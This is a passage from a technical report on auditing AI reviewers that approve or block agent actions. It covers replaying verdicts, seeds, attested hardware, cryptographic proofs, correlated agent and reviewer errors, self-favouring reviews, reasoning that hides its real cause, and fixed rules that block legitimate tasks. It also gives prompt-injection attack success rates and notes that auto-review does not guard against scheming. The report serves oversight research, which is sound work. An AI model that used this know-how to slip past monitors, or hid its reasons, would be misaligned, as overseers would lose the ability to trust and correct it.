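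A reviewer that uses tools is also harder to audit, because two runs can reach the same verdict from different evidence. When Khatchadourian gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of data problems to investigate, the model made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in a decision to quarantine a record, but one also called a tool that escalates the problem to a person.

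The auditor must also decide what the tools return during a rerun. Live data may have changed since the review, and stored results won't cover anything the reviewer didn't look up the first time. Mandl and colleagues propose deciding before the run which properties of a result matter to the process. For a reviewer, these might be the verdict and the rule it applied, so a differently worded explanation would not count as a mismatch.

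### Using the recorded seed

An auditor can attribute much less to chance if the engine recorded the seed. Many servers pick a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so an auditor who has the seed and the model can recompute the totals.

In the earlier case, "allow" scores 0.4 higher than "deny" and so has a 60% chance. If the seed adds 0.1 to "allow" and 0.9 to "deny", "deny" wins by 0.9 to 0.5. If the log still records an allow, the auditor can't attribute that to an unlikely draw, because the seed fixes the draw. Rounding is also an unlikely cause, because the totals aren't close.

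*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a verification method built on this principle. It measures how far each recorded token falls short of the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen with the same seed. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. A single token seldom carries enough information, so the method averages over many. It could almost perfectly detect a heavily compressed model from 300 tokens of output. If a reviewer answers in one token, an auditor would probably need more than 300 verdicts, because most requests are easy and a compressed model would give the same answer.

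Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which the provider sends along with the output. These detected the compressed model from two tokens and required no shared seed. But they show only that the model could have processed a given text, not that it wrote it. A provider could write "allow" itself, run the model over that word and attach a valid fingerprint. This is a serious gap for an audit of verdicts, because the verdict is the part someone would have a motive to change.

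Both methods require the model's files. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that a customer of a closed model has neither the files nor the seed, and can't see any instructions the provider adds. The customer can still rerun reviews through the provider's service, but then relies on the provider for both the test and the original verdict.

### Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

A provider can instead create evidence when it produces the verdict. A signed receipt is the simplest kind, though Song observes that it comes from the party the customer wants to check. The receipt prevents the provider from later denying the verdict, but it does not show which model ran.

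Attested hardware adds a second party, the chip's manufacturer. The model runs in a protected part of the machine, and the hardware signs a statement of which software is running there. The slowdown depends heavily on the chip and the configuration. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found that protection reduced total output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for one model (15%) and from 994 to 820 for another (17%). The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower figure. The wait for the first token, which is most of the delay for a reviewer that answers in one token, grew by 22% and 28%.

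*Confidential LLM Inference (2025)* found lower losses, of 4% to 8%, on the same type of chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found losses on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

Attestation is weakest when the organisation under audit has physical access to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack in which a small device attached to the memory defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek, and the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's chips. An attested verdict is therefore more convincing from a cloud provider with no stake in the outcome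 than from the audited company's own servers.

Cryptographic proofs let an auditor check a model's computation without trusting a chip. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how they work in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The provider first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to a particular model. It then expresses the model's computation as a large set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them, without revealing the model. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because it must account for every intermediate value and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for.

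The timings below come from Song; *Seal, Then Sample*; *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured the older system zkLLM; and *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026). They indicate only the order of magnitude, because the hardware and the strength of the guarantees differ.

| System | What it proved | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
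| zkLLM | One inference by a model with 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Seal, Then Sample | One inference by a model with 70 billion parameters | 13.9 hours | 46 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | One response by a model with 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| zkAgent | One run of a coding assistant | 100 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

At these speeds an agent could not wait for a proof before each action, though the provider could produce one afterwards. Faster systems are appearing. Xia and colleagues list the company Attestable's figure of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* cuts the work during the call to 5.8 milliseconds, in exchange for weaker security assumptions and a larger proof.

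Proving only a sample of reviews also reduces the work. In *IMMACULATE (2026)*, the server commits to the scores behind each choice it makes in every call, but produces a proof only for the calls an auditor selects. If a provider had falsified 1% of its verdicts, a random selection of 300 would include at least one falsified verdict about 95% of the time.

Borderline verdicts are still hard to verify. Most proof systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and Song notes that this version can choose a different token from the real model when two tokens are nearly tied. An honest provider then cannot produce a proof for the verdict it gave. Song's system avoids this problem by checking random parts of the real computation, but its default settings tolerate irregularities in up to half of the generated tokens. In a review with 300 tokens of reasoning, someone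 could change the one word that gives the verdict and stay far below that limit.

Song's system also does not stop a provider from trying different random numbers until it gets an answer it likes. The proof would still be valid, because the model did produce that "allow" answer on that input. To know whether it was the first answer or the tenth, the auditor again needs a complete record of the attempts.

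### After the provider retires the model

Once a model is gone, no one can rerun it, but an auditor can still use other evidence. Replay still works because it uses only stored responses. If the organisation kept a proof, the auditor can check it without the model's files. A signed attestation also remains usable, though a later attack on the hardware may reduce its value.

Once the old reviewer is unavailable, an auditor cannot learn anything new about it. If someone disputes an allow decision from last year, the auditor can no longer find out whether the model would have denied the same request seven times in ten. Running its successor shows what the current reviewer would do, which may help in deciding whether to change a rule, but it is weak evidence of what the old one was likely to do.

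An organisation can prepare for the retirement of a reviewer's model by saving the probabilities of "allow" and "deny" with each verdict, if the provider supplies them. When a reviewer answers in one token, an auditor can learn more from a recorded probability of 0.6 than from 20 reruns. Saved probabilities are less useful when the reviewer reasons before answering, so the organisation can also rerun a sample of that reviewer's important and borderline reviews before the announced retirement date and keep the results.

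### Judging whether the verdict was right

A verdict can pass a strict replay, recur in every rerun, carry a valid proof and still be wrong. Jarmak distinguishes between whether a checker ran properly on the intended item and whether it can tell acceptable work from unacceptable work. All the methods described so far address only the first question. To answer the second, somebody has to compare the action with the policy and the facts.

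An auditor should assess the verdict twice, once using only what the reviewer saw and once using everything now known. Suppose a reviewer allowed an agent to cancel a job that turned out to belong to another team. If the input included the owner's name, the reviewer overlooked it, and clearer instructions might help. If the input contained nothing about ownership, the verdict may have been reasonable on the evidence, and the engine needs to supply more context. The auditor needs the exact input to tell these cases apart.

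Denials are few enough to examine one by one, but dangerous actions that the reviewer allowed are hard to find. In the earlier example with Anthropic's March error rates and ten dangerous actions in 10,000, about one allowed action in 5,900 was dangerous. An auditor who examined 1,000 randomly chosen allowed actions would have a 16% chance of finding at least one dangerous one. She will find more by concentrating on actions that could do serious damage and on reviews that produce different verdicts when rerun. But this sample will have a higher error rate than the whole log, so she must weight the results before quoting an overall rate.

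### What a written reason is evidence of

Many reviewers also write a reason for their verdict, but an auditor cannot assume that it explains how the model reached that verdict. A reason written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, but may still leave out what mattered most. *Faithful or Fabricated? (2026)*, a study of model judges, summarises earlier experiments in which researchers planted hints in questions. The hints clearly affected the models' answers, but the models often did not mention them in their reasoning.

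The reviewer's stated reason still gives the auditor something to check. For example, if the reviewer wrote that the user approved the action, the auditor can look for the approval in the stored input. A false statement of this kind is an audit finding whether or not it caused the verdict.

An auditor can test whether a stated reason mattered by changing the fact it cites and rerunning the review. Suppose a reviewer said it denied an upload because the destination was public, and it denies the upload again in 18 of 20 reruns. The auditor then makes the destination private and runs the review 20 more times. If the denials fall to 2, the destination mattered. If there are still 17, the verdict probably depended on something else. The auditor should also try an irrelevant edit of similar size, because a change in wording alone can change the results.

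A stated reason can be true but incomplete. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave 20 models the rules and the request and had them explain denials made by rule systems. The default prompt asked for a few sentences for the audit log. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either was enough for a denial. The model correctly cited the assets but didn't mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

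Because the rules were known, the study could calculate exactly whether changing the cited facts could reverse a decision. For 37% of the explanations that named at least one correct reason in full, changing those facts would still have left the requester denied. The strongest models did much better. In cases with several reasons for denial, changing the facts they cited could lead to approval 92% to 99% of the time. Asking for every rule that applied helped most of the weaker models.

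These models were explaining decisions made by fixed rules, not their own verdicts. A model reviewer's explanation is harder to check for completeness, because nobody has a list of everything that would have led it to deny. But an incomplete explanation affects an agent similarly. If the reviewer objects to both the destination and the contents of an upload but mentions only the destination, the agent may change the destination and be denied again, which counts toward the limit on repeated denials.

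The study also shows that an audit of explanations can go wrong if it checks only whether the cited reasons are correct. Model judges asked that question passed nearly every explanation, including those a requester could act on and still be denied. When a strong judge was asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, its answers closely matched the calculated results.

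## When the reviewer and the agent make the same mistake

An organisation deciding how far to rely on a reviewer needs to know how many bad actions will get past the agent and the reviewer together:

P(unblocked bad action) = P(agent proposes it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the agent proposed it)

Say 1% of an agent's proposals are bad. If the reviewer misses 10% of bad actions whatever their source, it lets through 10 bad actions in every 10,000 proposals. If the reviewer tends to err on the same cases as the agent, it might miss 40% of this agent's bad actions and let through 40 in every 10,000 proposals. A general test of the reviewer could still show a 10% miss rate.

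Suppose an agent faces 100 situations in which a harmful action is tempting. It proposes the harmful action in 20 of them, and the reviewer would miss the harm in 10 of the 100. If their errors are independent, about 2 of the reviewer's 10 misses fall among the agent's 20 harmful proposals, so the reviewer misses about 10% of them. If 8 of the misses fall there, it misses 40%. The reviewer would still recognize the harm in 90 of the 100 situations, but in 78 of those the agent would not have proposed the harmful action.

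A miss rate is therefore most informative when the test cases come from the agent that the reviewer will check. Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on Claude Code's own actions, so that figure reflects at least some of the errors that the agent and reviewer share. OpenAI's 9.7% may not reflect such errors, because OpenAI measured it on synthetic cases.

Miss rates measured on mistakes are also weak evidence of how often a reviewer would miss deliberate concealment. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", meaning a model strategically hiding its intent.

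### One model in both roles

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models as agents and as reviewers of agent actions. The agents were given office tasks in which no single screen shows anything wrong. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the water temperature as 40 °C, and another says the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

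In a separate call, the researchers showed the same model the relevant pages and asked whether the action should proceed. They counted how often each model missed the harm as a reviewer, both across all the harmful tasks and across those where it had caused the harm as an agent.

| Model | Missed, all harmful tasks | Missed, tasks where it did the harm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 6.5% | 11.9% |
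| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, reasoning | 2.7% | 11.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 38.4% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, no reasoning | 27.3% | 36.4% |

Every model was worse at catching the harm it had done itself. The ratio was largest in the second row, where the review missed 9 of the agent's 78 harmful actions, compared with about 2 if the errors had been independent. With so few misses, the true ratio is uncertain. Even so, a second call to the same model would have stopped 81% to 88% of the harm done by the three reasoning agents. Reasoning models also objected to 9% to 15% of harmless versions of the tasks.

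The researchers gave these reviewers an advantage by picking out the relevant pages for them. In another experiment, they paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final click and asked it in the same session whether to go ahead. With reasoning on, harmful confirmations fell only from 75.9% to 64.4%. The agent kept only its three latest screenshots, and it seldom objected when the decisive fact had appeared in an email several steps earlier.

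Asking for a review within the agent's own session can also bias the review in the action's favor. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on tasks that included code changes and computer actions. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own previous turn than when the same action appeared in a new conversation.

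When the model rated software fixes in a new conversation, its ratings separated working fixes from failing ones with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its ratings scored 0.92 in the turn after it wrote the fix and 0.89 in the same turn. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference.

The bias was also much weaker for actions from another model or a person, so a test on a fixed set of examples can make a self-reviewing agent look more reliable than it is. Claude Code and Codex make a separate call for the review, which should avoid most of this bias. A separate call does not remove errors in the model's judgment, since the reviews in the table above were separate calls too.

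### Different models, similar errors

Studies of exam questions suggest that a reviewer's errors are related to the agent's even when the two come from different developers, which makes the reviewer less useful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

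*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Shared errors can look like favouritism. A judge without an answer key may mark a wrong answer correct because it would have given the same one, and so overrate models that share its mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider.

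In tests of nine judges and 39 other models, Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The effect extends to similar models from other developers, so an organisation cannot remove it just by choosing a reviewer from a different developer.

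However, judges do not always favour their own model family. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an agent that maintains documentation, and compares a judge from the agent's model family with a panel from three other families. The same-family judge called 164 of 1,121 statements incorrect, while the panel called 57 incorrect. The same-family judge also preferred the agent's text less often when rating usefulness. It was more generous on one measure, preferring the agent's repaired answers in 30 of 35 cases, compared with 25 for the panel.

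Recent models from different companies still share many errors when they compare texts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate m and an error correlation ρ, the chance that the second errs when the first does is

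m + ρ(1 − m) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60.

The second judge would therefore repeat about 60% of the first one's errors, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Part of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. When judges are this accurate, a few wrongly labelled pairs would make up a large share of their apparent errors, and all three would be marked wrong on those pairs.

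Different coding agents also fail on the same work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents from four developers 280 chains of 20 programming requests. On 16% of the chains, all ten agents failed on their first attempt. If their failures had been independent, all ten would be expected to fail on fewer than one chain. Models that reviewed finished code without knowing who wrote it were right only 53% of the time, so reviewers can do badly even when they have no author to favour.

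### Another model or another source of information

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these two ways of making reviews of agent actions more independent. The proposed actions included changing databases, restarting jobs and changing access rights. Many were unsafe because the agent had read out-of-date information, such as an approval that someone had since revoked.

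An action went ahead only if two review calls approved it. The first call always used the same data source as the agent. The experiment varied the model and data source in the second call and measured how many of 849 unsafe proposals each pair approved.

| Second review call | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

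Changing the data source reduced wrong approvals by about 41 percentage points, compared with about 11 for changing the model. On the shared data, the second model alone approved 63.6% of the unsafe proposals, and also requiring the first model's approval stopped almost none of these.

These effects may differ in size for commercial reviewers, because the reviewing models tested had only about 4 billion parameters and the researchers chose how often the data was out of date. When every source was degraded, even a different model with its own source approved 41% of the unsafe proposals. Better evidence also helps only if the reviewer can interpret it. A second source gave no benefit in a test on financial tables, where one reviewer approved 17% of wrong answers using a corrupted table and 20% using the correct one.

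Both changes have drawbacks. Using another vendor's model may give a second company access to the organisation's data, and it makes the organisation depend on two providers' services and retirement dates. The other model may also raise more false alarms. In this test, it wrongly rejected 31% of the safe proposals on the shared data, compared with 12% for the first model. An independent data source requires another query and a system to maintain it. The first model's wrongful rejections rose to 27% with that source, which was sometimes out of date.

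Claude Code withholds the agent's text from the reviewer, which removes a source of persuasion but adds no new facts. A read-only check by the reviewer adds independent evidence only if it uses a different source from the one the agent used. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend attaching a record of its origin to every tool result, and treating checks that depend on the same source as a single point of failure. An auditor could then tell whether two approvals in a log used separate evidence.

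### A panel or one strong reviewer

An organisation can also have several reviewers check each action. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes giving each reviewer a different concern, so that one might check the agent's permissions while another considers the consequences for other systems. It notes that this takes more computing, human effort and time, and that reviewers who agree may all have relied on the same incorrect information.

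Shared errors limit how much each extra reviewer adds. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their ten judges based on open-weight models had a correlation of 0.206, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The GPT, Claude and Grok trio was equivalent to about 1.4. These figures describe how much statistical evidence the votes contain and do not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

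A panel whose members can each block an action has a similar limit. If three reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions independently, only 0.1% get past all three. But if 6% of bad actions fool every model of a given kind, adding more models of that kind cannot bring the miss rate below 6%. False alarms also add up with each added reviewer, as they do when a single reviewer gets several chances to deny an action.

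Panel members may also disagree because they interpret the policy differently. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most answers in fields such as finance to be unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other five judges were more permissive. If any member could block an answer, the panel would in effect adopt Haiku's interpretation. The organisation should therefore decide what the policy means before it counts votes.

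The case for a single strong reviewer is that the number of bad actions that get through matters more than how different the models are. A reviewer that misses 6% of the agent's bad proposals is better than one that misses 10%, even if only the first shares any of the agent's errors.

Norman and colleagues found that judges' accuracy on 350 questions with objectively correct answers ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if their errors were fully independent, about 35 judges as accurate as Qwen would be needed for a majority vote to match Gemini. Gemini cost ten times as much per unit of input, so one call to it would also be cheaper than 35 calls to Qwen. In OpenAI's tests for Auto-review, more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and recognising what the user wanted.

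A stronger reviewer can still share the agent's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of text grading, found that judges' errors remained correlated when each vendor's higher-tier model did the grading.

Whether adding weaker models to a panel helps depends on how much less accurate they are. On Hossain and colleagues' general set of answer pairs, the GPT, Claude and Grok trio reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, against 91.5% for a mixed panel of six leading commercial models and five open-weight ones. On a safety set, where the trio's members averaged only 71% and the open-weight models 65%, the mixed panel reached 71.3% against the trio's 68.0%.

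The averages for the general set also give a rough idea of the downside of using a weaker model for a second opinion. When one of the six commercial models was wrong, another repeated the error about 50% of the time and an open-weight model about 43% of the time. But when the first model was right, another commercial model wrongly disagreed in about 6% of cases, and an open-weight model in about 33%.

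## Model reviewers compared with fixed rules

An organisation can also keep models out of the decision altogether, which avoids having a reviewer that repeats the acting agent's mistakes. A fixed rule runs in microseconds and always gives the same result for the same input, and people can inspect it before it takes effect. A persuasive message in a retrieved document cannot change its result. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company that one incident could severely damage needs to know whether it can rule an action out, and that models can only make the action less likely.

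The case for model reviewers is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Trębacz and colleagues gave up determinism for this "expressivity", which lets their reviewer weigh what the user asked for and judge commands that no rule mentions. In a *VeriWeave Govern* test, two people independently labelled 150 proposed company actions as allow, review or deny, and agreed on all of them. The model Gemma 4 31B matched their labels in 97.3% of cases, and three fixed-rule engines each matched them in 80.0%. Neither the model nor the engines allowed an action that the people would have stopped. Each engine made 30 errors, all of which sent a permissible action to a person for review, because the encoded policy was more cautious than the two people. The gap therefore reflects how these particular rules were written as well as the limits of fixed rules.

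### Two comparisons on airline tasks

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, compared the two methods on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy, in this case an airline's. A model had written the ten fixed rules from that policy in advance. The model reviewer read the conversation each time the agent proposed to change a record. The agent attempted 50 tasks five times under each setup.

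| | No check | Fixed rules | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks that succeeded in all five runs | 20% | 32% | 38% |
| Average time per run | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Model calls for checking, in 250 runs | 0 | 0 | 347 |

The rules and the reviewer did not differ statistically significantly in task success, but 50 tasks are too few to show that they are equally good. For the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs, the 95% interval for the difference extends from 6 percentage points in favour of the rules to 18 in favour of the reviewer.

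The difference in speed is much clearer. The reviewer added 74% to the running time, while the rules took about 3 microseconds per decision. The reviewer also needed a good model. When it ran on a local model, only 16% of tasks succeeded in all five runs, significantly fewer than with the rules. This matters to an organisation that cannot send customer data to an outside provider.

Yu and colleagues, who work at the company Corners, tested their own system against their own reconstruction of a rival. They have published the rules they enforced but not the software.

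*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports a different result from comparing its reviewer with ToolGuard, an existing system that turns policy documents into program code. The table gives the share of 50 airline tasks that succeeded in all four runs.

| Acting agent | No check | ToolGuard's fixed rules | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
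| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard performed worse mainly because it refused legitimate changes. Of the 26 tasks that required changing a booking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 in all four runs with no check on its actions, 5 with ToolGuard and 15 with the reviewer.

ToolGuard's rules do not receive the conversation, so they cannot check whether the customer agreed to a change. Kang and colleagues prove that any checker with this limit must sometimes err. The agent might propose the same booking after a clear "yes" or without asking, and a checker given only the booking must treat both cases alike. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from a version of their own reviewer, it let no changes through in 104 runs that needed one.

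Much of the reviewer's advantage over ToolGuard may therefore come from using more information, which a fixed rule can do too. The rules in *NOMOS* do use the customer's messages, which may be why they performed about as well as a reviewer when ToolGuard did not.

A third study, *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), tested a rule system and a model judge, both developed by other researchers. It used Gemma 4 as the acting agent and measured how often all five runs of a task succeeded. In one domain, the rate was 51% with no check, 62% with the rules and 28% with the judge. In a retail domain, it was 16% with no check and 19% with either the rules or the judge. The study's own system, which adds advice on what to do next, outperformed both the rules and the judge.

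### Running cost and delay

The delay a review adds varies widely. In *VeriWeave Govern*, the model took 1.34 seconds per decision on average, and two of the rule engines took 2 and 9 milliseconds, though they ran on different systems. If reviews account for all the extra time in Yu and colleagues' test, each took about 11 seconds.

Using a smaller reviewer lowers the total cost only modestly, because the acting agent still has to run. When Kang and colleagues replaced their GPT 5.4 reviewer with GPT 5.4-mini, the cost per run fell by about 13%. The share of tasks that succeeded every time fell by 6 percentage points, but was still 6 points higher than with no check.

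Fixed rules can also add hidden overhead. ToolGuard made 7 to 10 extra database reads in each run that required a change, because its rules had to look up the facts they tested. But fixed rules don't depend on a model provider being available. The reviewer in *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks made through conversation, makes one model call per proposed change and lets the change through if that call fails, so an engine built this way would have no review during an outage.

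### What fixed rules refuse and miss

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The share of the airline agent's completed changes that broke one of those rules fell from 66.3% with no check to 2.6% with the compiled rules. In retail it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also carried out 116 changes instead of 353, after the engine refused 226 attempts.

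Some of the refusals were mistakes. One rule, based on the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", also refused cabin changes on those flights, which another clause permits. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it after Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the refused calls against the full policy. But the model made errors that a simple rule would have avoided, such as judging bookings made 23 hours earlier to be too old for a 24-hour cancellation window.

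Writing a fixed rule also forces the organisation to choose one reading of an ambiguous sentence in advance, whereas a model reviewer might choose differently from one call to the next. For example, the airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change. Under the fixed rules, each "yes" covers only one change, while Claude let one "yes" cover a whole list of changes that the agent had announced. The unchecked agent's violation rate was 66.3% under the rules and 36.8% on Claude's reading.

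The largest loss of useful work came in an office messaging test. The rules let the agent act only on people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. They reduced the attack success rate from 70.5% to zero, but also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. A user who asks for a summary of "the article Bob posted" doesn't name its address, so the rules block it just as they would block an address that an attacker had planted in a message.

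In banking, the loss was only 8.3 points and was not statistically significant. Users usually name the payee or have paid the same person before. However, the exemption for known payees left a gap. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the attacker's message led the agent to pay someone in the account's history, and the rules allowed it.

Rules also enforce only what someone has encoded. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two clauses that the model had never turned into rules. One restricts where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. A reviewer that receives the whole policy can apply such clauses, though it may still miss them.

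### Rules that a model writes in advance

*NOMOS* takes a middle course, in which a model writes the rules once and ordinary code enforces them:

1. Code splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A model reads the clauses five times and proposes rules. It can only combine the agent's existing tools with conditions from a fixed list, such as "the cabin is basic economy", for which people have already written the code.
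3. Code repairs or rejects proposals that cannot work, and keeps those that win a majority across the five readings.
4. The program writes out the remaining rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

The airline policy took 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with a hosted model.

Without any of the checks in step 3, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have started. With the checks on, none of the rules had such a defect. A frontier model made some of the same kinds of errors, so using a stronger model to write the rules does not remove the need for checks.

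A rule can also run correctly but misstate the policy. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on old runs. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful runs.

Anand and colleagues use invented cases to find formal rules that misstate the manual they came from. One model translates the manual into rules, and another writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. Code then compares the labels with the results of applying the rules, and where they differ, the models revise whichever is wrong. The team notes that agreement between the labels and the results does not prove that the rules capture every requirement.

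*LEANGUARD* relies on people for this step. A model drafts the policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and people correct the drafts. This produced 45 rules in 583 lines for three customer-service domains. The proofs establish that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules, but they cannot detect errors in translating the original policy.

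In tests with five Qwen models, unchecked agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, while checked agents carried out none. This shows that enforcement works, but not that the rules are right, because the same rules define what counts as a violation. A model judge that read the original policy flagged 9.7% of unchecked runs and 6.5% of checked ones, though some of its flags were mistaken.

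The agent completed 70.9% of tasks when each denial came with an explanation and 72.7% when its actions were unchecked, a difference that was not significant. In a separate test of attacks, the deployment granted permission to read but not to write. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Compiling rules in advance makes an audit much easier. A model reviewer's output can vary at every proposed action, while compiled rules can vary only when someone compiles a new version, which people can read before it takes effect. In the airline test, an auditor could compare ten rules with their source sentences instead of checking the reviewer's 347 separate verdicts. She could also use the rules to recompute later decisions, the advantage Kaptein and colleagues sought by requiring deterministic policies. *LEANGUARD*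 reports that replaying its logs reproduced all 7,720 decisions.

How useful the reading is depends on how the rules are written. A compliance officer can compare a one-line rule with its clause, but few could check hundreds of lines of Lean this way.

Each new version of the rules needs its own approval, because the same policy can produce different rules. When Yu and colleagues compiled their travel policy twice, one version checked whether the user had named a calendar event or its participants. The other checked only whether the user had asked for some kind of change, so it let an attacker's event through because the user had asked for an email. *VeriWeave Govern* recommends running stored cases through a new version before it goes live, to list every decision that would change.

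Results can still vary under fixed rules when a model supplies the facts that the rules use. Anand and colleagues' rules need a model during the run to turn free text into labels, such as whether a journey is shorter than 500 km, so the log must also hold those labels. This labeling costs up to 1.2 cents per test case with the most expensive model used.

### When rules overrule a model

*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) measured the effect of letting fixed rules overrule a model's decisions. The test used 600 written cases about company policy, with no agent taking actions. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2%, but the effect varied greatly by type of case.

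| Type of case | Model decides | Rules can overrule the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |
| Compliance checks | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Questions about a policy | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Risk classification | 70.7% | 47.3% |

The rules changed 401 decisions. They corrected 181 wrong answers, made 137 right ones wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 83. The rules got every conflict right, but so would a rule that sends all conflicts to review, because the right answer in each of those cases was "needs review". On the other 450 cases, the rules lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had also studied errors on these cases while developing the rules, so the rules may do worse on new ones.

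They recommend fixed rules for explicit prohibitions, missing mandatory evidence and required escalations. For ambiguous classifications and questions of interpretation, they would rely more on evidence and human review.

### Rules first, then the reviewer

Hong and colleagues recommend enforcing requirements in code wherever possible and using models for the rest. The tiers of Claude Code and the sandbox in Codex divide the work in a similar way. A simple layered engine would work like this:

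1. If a rule forbids the action, the engine blocks it, and no reviewer can reverse the block.
2. If no rule forbids the action and a rule classes it as harmless, the action runs.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer.

In synthetic tests of *VeriWeave Govern*, the engine wrongly allowed 21% of all cases when prohibitions no longer took priority, and 13% when unknown actions were no longer sent to review by default.

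Layering reduces the delay. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer. Those reviews would take about 16 minutes at 1.34 seconds each, compared with 3.7 hours for reviewing every action. Checking all 10,000 actions against fixed rules would take 0.03 seconds at 3 microseconds each.

Adding fixed rules to a model reviewer can reduce misses. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions and the reviewer misses 17% of those it sees. Without rules, 17 get through. If rules stop 70 of them, the reviewer lets through about 5 of the other 30. The real number would probably be higher, because the actions that no rule covers tend to be ambiguous.

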